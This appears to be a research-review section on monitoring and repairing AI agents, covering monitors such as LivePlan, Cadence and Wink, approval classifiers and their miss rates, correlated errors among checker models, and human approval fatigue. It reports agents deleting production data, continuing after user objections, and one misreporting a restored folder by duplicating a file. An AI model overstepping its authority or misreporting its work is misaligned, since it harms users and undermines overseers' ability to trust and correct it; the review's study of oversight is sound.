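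A monitor can use one method to detect a problem and another to advise on it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, argue that a model asked to diagnose and correct an agent tends to find a problem even when there is none. Their monitor, LivePlan, uses fixed rules to decide whether a coding agent is in trouble and calls a language model only for advice. It blocks an agent that tries to submit a patch without testing it. If the agent has spent more than seven steps looking through files, LivePlan adds advice but lets it continue, because a hard problem may need a long search.

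### Monitors that must approve an action

A blocking monitor has to approve an action before it runs. Anthropic has recorded cases in which its agents deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction, or tried to change the structure of a production database. *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier (a model that sorts its input into categories) that, in the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, reviews each tool call for potentially destructive actions such as mass file deletion.

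OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, needs approval only for actions outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. In *Auto-review*, a separate agent can give that approval instead of a person. OpenAI reports that Codex then stops for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. After a refusal, Codex often finds a safer way to continue.

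The agent has to wait for each of the monitor's decisions. If a review takes three seconds and an agent takes 200 actions, the reviews add ten minutes. Reviewing only risky actions or using fixed rules reduces the delay. LivePlan's rules take a few milliseconds, while the average delay from its adviser ranged from 5.8 to 39.5 seconds, depending on the models and tasks.

A blocking monitor can also refuse sound actions, and attempts to avoid this may let more dangerous ones through. Anthropic's classifier has two stages, and gu-log (2026), a website, relays the company's test results:

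| Part of the classifier | Real tool calls blocked by mistake | Real overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The full system wrongly blocks far fewer actions but misses more than twice as many dangerous ones. The miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 examples.

Claude Code's auto mode did much worse in a test with deliberately ambiguous cases, where permitted and forbidden targets were close together. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, another second-hand account, reports that it missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. Everyday use probably contains fewer borderline cases, but the test suggests that a low error rate in ordinary work doesn't carry over to them.

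### Monitors that report late

An asynchronous monitor reads the trace while the agent keeps working. The agent loses almost no time, but it can do more damage before an alarm arrives. Suppose the monitor starts a check every five steps, and the agent takes three more steps while each check runs. If an error is equally likely at any step, the agent takes an average of two further steps before the next check starts and five before it receives advice. In the worst case, it takes seven steps before it receives advice.

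A five-step delay may not matter if the agent is reading files. But the PocketOS agent deleted a production volume with one command, and a monitor that reports afterwards could not have prevented it. Late advice can also be redundant, because agents that recover from an error by themselves typically do so in two or three steps.

Even when an agent waits for every check, advice can come too late if the checks are too far apart. Liu and colleagues describe a coding agent that received advice every five steps. By step 10, it had found the faulty code, but the adviser wrongly told it to keep searching. The adviser suggested a repair after step 15, when the agent had already decided to end the run.

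*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how the interval between a monitor's interventions affects a coding agent's success. The agent tried to fix 300 real bugs alone, then repeated the tasks with a monitor that paused it to give advice. Of the 155 tasks it had failed alone, it solved 23.9% with advice every three steps and 14.2% with advice every 15. It solved at least 88.3% of the 145 it had solved alone at every interval tested, so frequent checks mainly helped with tasks the agent had previously failed.

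Their own monitor, Cadence, adjusts the interval between checks to the agent's progress. It first checks after five steps and adds two steps to the interval each time the agent seems to be doing reasonably well. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, Cadence discards its proposed action, asks for another and returns to checking every five steps. With Cadence, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 42.3% of the tasks, compared with 17.0% alone and 34.0% with advice every five steps. The agent with Cadence also used fewer tokens than the agent alone.

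Cadence worked better when it could discard the agent's proposed action. A version that could only give advice solved 35.0% of the tasks, and one that discarded the action at every check solved 38.0%. Both did worse than the version that chose between advising and discarding. The advice-only version also used about 12% more tokens than the always-discard version, partly because the agent needed extra steps to repair mistakes that advice had not stopped.

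The monitor in these tests ran GPT-5.2, and some of the improvement may have come from its help with the programming. An agent running GPT-5-mini gained only 4.7 percentage points, although it also finished in fewer steps and so received fewer checks. The study doesn't show how much harm it does when the monitor's messages arrive late, because Wang, Ye and colleagues paused the agent during every check to keep the monitor's speed from affecting the comparison.

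### Wink, an asynchronous monitor at Meta

Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, tested an asynchronous monitor in a coding assistant that thousands of developers at Meta use. In runs that developers had marked with "Dislike", they identified three kinds of misbehaviour: the agent departed from its instructions, got stuck in a loop, or kept calling a tool incorrectly. A model-based classifier then flagged at least one of these in 29.2% of nearly 43,000 runs. Some of those runs may have been sound, because the team required at least 80% of the classifier's detections to be correct, not all of them.

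Wink works in five steps:

1. Every few steps, the agent program sends a copy of the trace to an observer, which is another language model. The agent keeps working.
2. The observer looks for the three kinds of misbehaviour and writes a correction if it finds one.
3. After each of the agent's actions, the program checks whether the observer has replied.
4. If there is a correction, the program inserts it into the agent's context as a system reminder, which the developer does not see.
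5. The agent chooses its next action with the correction in its context.

In one run, a developer asked the agent to use a particular code-review tool in its thorough mode. The agent started gathering and reading the code changes itself instead. Wink told it which tool to call and with what settings, and the agent then did as the developer had asked.

To measure recovery, Nanda and colleagues had a language model read each run up to 15 steps past the correction. The model counted a run as recovered if the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making clear progress. By this standard, agents recovered in 90.9% of 5,194 runs with a single correction and in 79.1% of 5,360 runs with several. The researchers checked the model's judgments on a few dozen runs and found that about 86% of the recoveries it reported were real.

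The 90.9% recovery rate for runs with a single correction is a poor measure of how much Wink helped. If a first correction fails, the observer is likely to send another, which moves the run into the group with several corrections. The single-correction group therefore contains a disproportionate share of successes. Across both groups, the recovery rate was 84.9%.

More importantly, some of these agents would have recovered unaided, as agents did from about half of the errors in ReInBench. If 80 of 100 misbehaving agents would recover alone and 85 recover with advice, the recovery rate is 85%, but the advice has helped only five agents.

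### What the A/B test found

In a 15-day A/B test, Nanda and colleagues switched Wink on for half of the assistant's live traffic and left it off for the other half. The two halves should contain similar work, and agents in both could recover by themselves, so comparing them should largely separate the effect of Wink's advice from unaided recovery.

| Measure | Change with Wink | Statistically significant? |
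|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) | Yes |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | Yes |
| Times an engineer had to intervene per session | −4.2% | Yes |
| Running time per session | −4.3% | No |

Tool-call failures fell by about two per 1,000 calls. These averages include the many sessions where nothing went wrong, so the effect was probably larger in sessions where something did. The test measured effort and failed calls but not whether the finished code was correct.

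A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. On part of the live traffic, Nanda and colleagues ran the observer every five steps but sent its corrections to only some of the agents. The observer found misbehaviour in 15.1% of checks on agents that received corrections and 18.6% of checks on those that did not. The difference may be less certain than their statistical test suggests, because the test treated repeated checks on the same run as independent.

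### The agent still has to carry out the correction

Wink diagnoses the failure from outside, but the failing agent makes the repair. Nanda and colleagues examined a sample of runs that had not recovered. The agent had ignored the advice in 37% of them and ended the task too early in another 22%.

With Cadence, agents ignored advice outright less often, but they commonly followed it only in part. Wang, Ye and colleagues examined 284 failures and attributed 57.7% to the monitor, usually because it had misdiagnosed the bug or given poor advice. In 39.4%, the agent accepted sound advice but strayed from it over the following steps, and in 2.8% the advice had no visible effect.

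Liu and colleagues describe an agent that received a correct list of the five changes a repair needed. The agent started making them, then decided that one was a mistake, undid it, and submitted an incomplete patch. A monitor can correct an agent's false belief in this way without correcting its poor judgement.

A monitor that can refuse actions depends less on the agent's cooperation. Wang, Ye and colleagues suggest that the monitor keep a list of the problems it has raised and refuse the final submission until the agent has fixed them all. LivePlan, by contrast, lets an action through after five consecutive refusals so that a disagreement can't stall the run forever.

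### How false alarms add up

Most of an agent's steps are sound, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and makes 20 errors. A monitor that detects 80% of errors catches 16. If it also flags 2% of the 980 sound steps, it raises about 20 false alarms. Of roughly 36 alarms in total, 16 are real:

share of alarms that are real = 16 ÷ (16 + 0.02 × 980) ≈ 45%

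*Learn then Bet* (2026) reports a much higher false-positive rate, 13.64%, for a monitor that saved about a third of a small coding agent's tokens. The table applies that rate and the 0.4% rate from Anthropic's test to the same 1,000 steps. The monitors had different tasks, so the table shows only the effect of the rate.

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
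|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 2% | 16 | 20 | 45% |
| 13.64% | 16 | 134 | 11% |

Some of the correct alarms are also unnecessary, because the agent would have fixed the error itself. If it would have fixed half of its errors, only 8 of the 36 alarms in the middle row concern an error that needs outside help.

A monitor can also appear useful because it intervenes often. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a rule-based monitor that took millionths of a second per run and withheld an agent's answer when the trace looked suspicious. It withheld about a third of GPT-4o mini's answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. But withholding answers at random would also lower that share. In a live comparison, the monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks. The same agent without a monitor got 100 of those tasks wrong, fewer than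 the roughly 130 expected among 186 tasks chosen at random, so the test gave no evidence that the monitor could pick out wrong answers.

### When to intervene

If an agent is likely to fix an error soon, interrupting it wastes time and may confuse it. ReCoF, a method Duan and colleagues built to predict such recoveries, takes as input the task and up to five steps ending at the error, including any screenshots. It compares this input with patterns from earlier errors whose outcomes are known, and separately uses a language model to assess how hard the error will be for the agent to fix. It then combines the two estimates, taking into account which model the agent runs.

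Duan and colleagues tested it on 238 errors from desktop tasks that it had not seen in training:

| Agent's model | Share of unresolved errors that ReCoF identified | Share of its warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4% | 72.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.9% | 71.1% |

ReCoF would have missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the unresolved errors, and about three in ten of its warnings would have gone to agents that later recovered. It still found more of the unresolved errors than a language model that made the prediction directly, which found 44% to 57%. The test started from errors that researchers had already confirmed, so it does not count the false alarms a monitor would raise on sound steps.

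Duan and colleagues did not test any interventions, so their results don't show whether acting on the predictions would help. If an agent can't recover because a network is down, for example, advice won't help either. Waiting is reasonable only while the agent can still undo the effects of an error, so a monitor should hold back an irreversible action even if the agent usually corrects itself.

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found that intervening can make an agent worse even when failures are predicted accurately. They trained a small model that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the model predicted a failure, software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its context. On a set of questions that require several pieces of information, an agent running MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time alone but about 38% when the software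 undid its actions.

The effect depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and intervention helps only if p is greater than d ÷ (r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, an agent failed 89% of the time, and intervention rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes. The threshold was therefore about 82%, and the success rate rose by almost five percentage points. An agent with the same r and d that failed only half the time would have lost 22 points.

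Nearly all the spoiled question-answering runs went wrong after an interruption in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. A single rollback often led it to abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction of failures would have raised success on these questions by only 4 to 8 points. More specific warnings did not fix this. Replacing the generic warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model raised success from 49.7% to 54.0% for Qwen-3-8B, which still did better without the monitor (57.0%). The same change lowered success from 36.7% to 24.7% for MiniMax-M2.1.

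LivePlan's results show how much a monitor can gain by spoiling fewer runs. Liu and colleagues compared it with an adviser that intervened every five steps on a set of hard programming tasks:

| Agent's model | Rescued by the regular adviser | Spoiled by the regular adviser | Rescued by LivePlan | Spoiled by LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35 | 16 | 33 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 11 | 38 | 2 |
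| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22 | 17 | 21 | 7 |

LivePlan rescued slightly fewer runs but spoiled far fewer, so its net result was better with all three models. Some runs would have switched between success and failure on a second attempt even without a monitor. LivePlan's rules look for patterns in the agent's behaviour, so they can miss a mistaken idea that the agent carries out in an orderly way. In Wang, Ye and colleagues' tests, LivePlan never intervened in 35 of the 152 runs that failed.

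Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching a monitor on. A pilot this size can detect a severe loss, but its estimates may be rough. An agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only five or six of 50 tasks, so there are very few successful runs for estimating how many the monitor would turn into failures.

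## Second agents that check or carry out the repair

With a monitor, the failed agent usually still makes the repair. An operator who doesn't want to depend on that agent can bring in a second one, either an evaluator agent that accepts or rejects a proposed or finished repair, or a repair agent that takes over the work. An evaluator only needs permission to read, so the worst it can do is give a wrong verdict, whereas a repair agent must be able to change the system and can also cause new damage.

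### What the second agent should receive

Both roles call for the same information, though they use it differently:

| Information | Use to an evaluator | Use to a repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original request | Defines a correct result | Defines what to restore and what work remains |
| A fresh reading of the system | Shows whether the result is correct | Shows what is missing or damaged |
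| A log of changes that the first agent could not edit | Reveals side effects of the repair | Lists the actions to reverse, and their order |
| Test results, along with the tests | Show which requirements nobody has tested | Show which parts still fail |

The table omits the first agent's own explanation because that explanation can mislead both. Suppose the agent that overwrote one invoice-07.pdf with another notices that it has only 39 files. It copies the surviving invoice under a new name and reports that all 40 are back. An evaluator that starts from this report may count the files, find 40 and accept the repair. If it starts from the owner's request and a saved copy of the original folders, it can see that two files are identical and one invoice is still missing.

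A repair agent can lose time in a similar way. According to the Gemini CLI agent's account, Gupta's files were in a folder that had never existed, so a successor that relied on it would have started searching there. An explanation may still contain useful clues, but the second agent should check each claim against the system before acting on it.

### Why a second opinion may add little

Two systems have correlated errors if they fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce. For an evaluator, the important cases are the repairs that are actually wrong:

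P(wrong repair accepted) = P(repair is wrong) × P(evaluator misses it | repair is wrong)

If 20% of repairs are wrong and the evaluator misses 10% of those, 2% of all repairs are wrong but accepted. If the evaluator shares enough of the repairer's mistakes to miss half of the wrong repairs, that figure rises to 10%. Assuming the evaluator accepts every sound repair, the share of accepted repairs that are wrong rises from about 2.4% to 11%.

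Running the evaluator again helps only with errors that it misses by chance. Suppose 20 of 100 repairs are wrong, and 8 of those rest on a mistaken assumption that the evaluator also makes, so it never catches them. On each check, it has a one-in-six chance of missing each of the other 12. On average, one check lets through 10 wrong repairs and two checks let through 8.3, but further checks can't reduce the number below 8. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for repeated checks by one model, or by several models that consistently miss the same errors.

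### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On a set of 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On another set, most of whose questions had ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices.

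Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for those factors. Choosing a checker from a different supplier may therefore not be enough to avoid shared errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

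An evaluator that works out its own answer and rejects any that differs will miss a wrong answer only if it also gets the question wrong and makes the same mistake. The 60% is therefore not the share of errors it would miss. If it gets half of the questions the first agent got wrong wrong as well, it misses 50% × 60% = 30% of the wrong answers, compared with about 17% if its mistakes matched only by chance.

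When Kim and colleagues used models as judges in this way, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. An evaluator weaker than the repairer may therefore reject sound repairs as well as accept faulty ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often simply by being right. They started from an existing measure:

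similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

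Goel and colleagues compared mistakes between models from different developers. Across 130 models, the mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose. They also had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key, and all nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). An agent that checks repairs need not rely on its own knowledge as these judges did, because it can read the system and run tests.

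More recent tests have also found shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

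### Independently written programs

Engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, which tries to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. The versions all process the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. This works best if the versions fail independently.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a missile-defence program from the same specification, without contact with each other. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* that, across a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. A few kinds of fault, mostly in geometric calculations, caused most of the shared failures.

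Ron and colleagues then repeated the experiment with coding agents, using the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed a screening test and were then tested on the million inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the supplier or the language often didn't change which inputs a program failed on. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

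Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for over half of all the failures. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their programs contained the same mistake. By the same logic, a second agent is more likely to catch an unusual slip in a repair than a misreading that most models tend to make.

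In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much voting among programs helps, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference, so telling the same model to act as a sceptical reviewer may not make its errors much more independent.

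Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, which seems to conflict with the results on multiple-choice questions. They measured whether programs failed the same tests, not whether they gave the same wrong answer, and they left out problems that most models solved or most models failed. It is therefore uncertain whether the best current models would make good checks on each other.

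### Changing the model or the evidence

A second agent with a fresh context can't see the first agent's reasoning, but if it runs on the same model, it has the same blind spots. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, working in a fresh context each time and without knowing which model had written the answer. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

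*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* recommends changing the evaluator's model family, the type of data it reads or the source of its evidence. For repairs, changing the source of evidence may help most. In a case like the DataTalks.Club deletion, the same model with access to the live servers might reject a plan that a different model would approve after reading the outdated state file.

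The paper also describes how to measure the remaining overlap. A developer collects wrong outputs from the system that the evaluator will check, because another system's errors wouldn't measure this overlap. The developer then runs the evaluator several times on each output. Repeated checks can catch errors that the evaluator accepts only occasionally, but not those it accepts every time.

### What the original agent knows

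The original agent has the advantage of knowing what it did and any instructions the user added along the way. But a second agent can learn much of this from the trace, as in KC and Budathoki's handover experiment.

A trace records what happened, but it may not show which step was decisive, meaning the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Wang and colleagues call finding the origin of a failure "root cause localization", also known as "failure attribution". They point out that *Who&When*, an earlier study, assumes that failures mainly arise at particular steps of a task. A failure may also begin before the first step, when the system misinterprets the request or assigns work to the wrong agents. The fault may also lie in how the system coordinated several agents, so there may be no single step or agent to blame.

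Outside models have had limited success at locating errors. In Tyen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 was right only about half the time. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on faults in cloud services. With GPT-4o, the system found the faulty component in 51.2% of 28 problems and identified the cause in 34.6% of 26. Misdiagnosis was also a common reason for failure in the Cadence experiments, which used the newer GPT-5.2 as the monitor.

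These tests used different material, and only the GPT-4 result measures how well a model finds the first mistake in a record of another model's reasoning. None shows that the original agent would have done better. Researchers could test this by asking the original agent and an outside model to find the first mistake in the same failed traces. They could then correct the step each one chose, restart the run from there and see which correction led to success more often.

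### STRATUS and reversible repairs

A repairer doesn't always need to find the cause. Engineers often restore a cloud service by restarting a component or reversing a recent change, and investigate later. STRATUS automates this work with four agents:

1. A detection agent reads logs and other measurements to find a failure.
2. A diagnosis agent looks for the faulty component and the cause. Like the detection agent, it can't change the system.
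3. A mitigation agent plans a repair and runs up to 20 commands.
4. An undo agent reverses those commands if the repair has made the system worse.

STRATUS measures how bad the system's state is with a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. STRATUS records the severity before each repair and keeps the changes only if the severity is no higher afterwards. In one example, installing a faulty software version raises it from 15 to 30, so the undo agent returns the system to 15. In another, a successful upgrade raises it from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11. Chen and colleagues call this guarantee transactional no-regression, meaning that after each finished or reversed repair, the system is no worse than when the failure was detected. Customers could still notice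 the temporary rise to 22.

The guarantee holds only if one agent at a time can change the system and every change can be reversed exactly. STRATUS rejects irreversible commands or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect reversal is difficult in practice, especially when a service interacts with outside systems. The guarantee also covers only what the severity score measures. A repair that loses an invoice could pass because the loss may not trigger an alert.

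To test the value of undoing failed repairs, the researchers ran three versions of STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 problems:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying from the state left by a failed repair solved only one more problem, while retrying from the original state solved seven more. The best rival agent solved six of the 13 problems, but it took an average of 223 seconds and cost $0.21.

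On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved half of 18 problems, while the rival solved 9.2%. But in eight problems it exploited a weakness in the benchmark: the planted fault disappeared when a component restarted. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix lasting faults such as a wrong setting. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, the evidence for such safeguards comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

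Dividing the work among agents does not in itself make their errors independent, and all of STRATUS's agents ran on the same model in each test. STRATUS's protection against a bad repair comes largely from the severity score and from an undo procedure that follows a fixed order. It also checks that alerts have cleared, users' requests succeed and components are healthy before it declares a problem solved. The benchmarks planted the original faults, so these results don't show how well STRATUS would repair damage caused by another agent.

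### Ranking repair plans before acting

An evaluator can also compare plans before anyone carries them out. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tests this on BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a Linux desktop. The tasks include recovering files, stopping malicious programs and dealing with exposed personal data. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel and must remove the message, check who still has access and send the file to the right people. Each situation appears twice, once with a 15-step limit and once with a 50-step limit.

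In the plan-ranking system, a language model writes ten recovery plans, and a second model chooses one for the agent to carry out. Li and colleagues trained the second model on 1,130 comparisons in which people had chosen the better of two plans. At 0.6 billion parameters, it is far smaller than the models that usually run agents. They compared the system with a version in which GPT-4.1 chose the plan using a written list of criteria, and with an agent that had no help choosing. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all three setups.

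People then watched pairs of complete recovery attempts and chose the better one. Li and colleagues converted these choices into ratings on a scale like the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two ratings, d, predicts how often one side wins:

P(win) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Comparison | Difference in rating | Predicted share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model against written criteria | 45 points | 56% |
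| Written criteria against unaided agent | 75 points | 61% |
| Trained model against unaided agent | 120 points | 67% |

Two equally rated methods would each win half the time, so the trained model's lead over the written criteria is small. The reported significance tests cover only the comparisons of each method with the unaided agent. Both ranking methods helped most when the agent had only 15 steps.

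The ratings show which attempt people preferred, not how many attempts repaired the damage, so one attempt will win the comparison even if both failed. People also often disagreed about which written plan was better, so the trained model learned from inconsistent judgements.

Li and colleagues assume that something else has already detected the harm. In practice, a monitor or a person would have to do that. If a monitor detects 80% of harmful states, the other 20% never reach the ranking model. A false alarm could also start a repair on a healthy system. The researchers created the harmful states with software, so the agent's context did not start out containing the reasoning that had caused the damage. An agent that had itself just exposed the spreadsheet might propose ten plans that all rest on the same false belief, and the ranking model could only choose among them.

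## Human review of failures and repairs

Many automatic safeguards fall back on a person when no automatic option is left. If the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the program stops and asks the user, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The user may know things that aren't in any log, such as which customer records matter most, but may also be unavailable or wrong.

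### Where a person can enter

A person can take part before the damage, during it or after it:

| What the person does | What they need to see | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Approves an action | The exact command, what it will change, and whether anyone can undo it | The agent, until the person answers |
| Answers an alarm | What set it off, what the agent has done since, and a way to stop it | The agent, if the monitor has paused it; otherwise nothing, and the damage can spread |
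| Chooses a repair plan | The known damage, what each plan would change, and what it would leave unrepaired | The repair |
| Checks the result | The original request, a fresh reading of the system, and what the tests do not cover | Anyone who depends on the result |
| Does the repair | All of the above, plus backups and the permission to use them | The whole service, possibly for days |

When an agent sends a person a request, it has to wait for them to notice it as well as answer it. A question that takes five seconds to answer can hold up the agent all night if it arrives after the agent's owner has gone home. In a "watch mode" like the one in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a person follows the agent live and can approve or veto its actions, which shortens the wait but takes up the person's time.

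Some designs let the agent act without waiting for human review. IT Brew describes a cleaning company whose agent updates job records and might overwrite a good one. CJ Combs, a consultant, added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary store and notifies an employee, who can undo a mistake. Undoing mistakes this way works for records the company controls, but not for a bank transfer.

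*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of real incidents, found that in 54 of 60 cases the user could intervene only late or not at all. In 17 of 42 cases, the user tried to interrupt and the agent received the objection but carried on. Because an agent can ignore a message, a stop button should cut off the agent's tools. These counts come from incidents that went wrong, so they don't show how often people stop an agent in time.

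### Approval prompts and fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and later put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company attributes the high rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. The rate alone can't prove this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the actions if 97% were safe.

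Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

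Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default in its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not hurt them. An engineer protecting her own production database might read more carefully, but the fall over the session would still be a concern.

By the same figures, a tired reviewer adds little to a classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

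Many users also turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or told the program to stop prompting them about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Experienced users seem to give agents more autonomy but also interrupt them more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers another Anthropic study from 2026, which drew on millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual instead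 of checking each action.

That may be a better use of attention, but the study doesn't show that the interruptions caught more errors. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans appear less often than permission prompts, and each describes a whole course of action. Some plan rejections probably reflect taste, since a user can dislike a plan that would have worked.

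### Checking finished work

Reviewers show automation bias when they accept a machine's suggestion too readily instead of looking for their own evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

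In the first, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

The second study compared ways of summarising a finished run. Reviewers correctly judged 39% of the faulty answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when given a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They took longer with the checklist, averaging 525 seconds per answer compared with 391. The two designs were tested on different tasks, which may account for part of the differences in results. Reviewers who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process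 can still include an error such as a misread price.

For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the agent's full trace and compared this interface with the ordinary trace:

| Measure | Ordinary trace | Trace with linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a faulty answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

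The published averages imply that reviewers accepted 11 of the 24 faulty answers with each interface. The better interface improved accuracy slightly, but only because reviewers wrongly rejected fewer correct answers. It also made them more confident in their mistakes. With only 12 people, the study could have missed a modest reduction in the number of faulty answers accepted.

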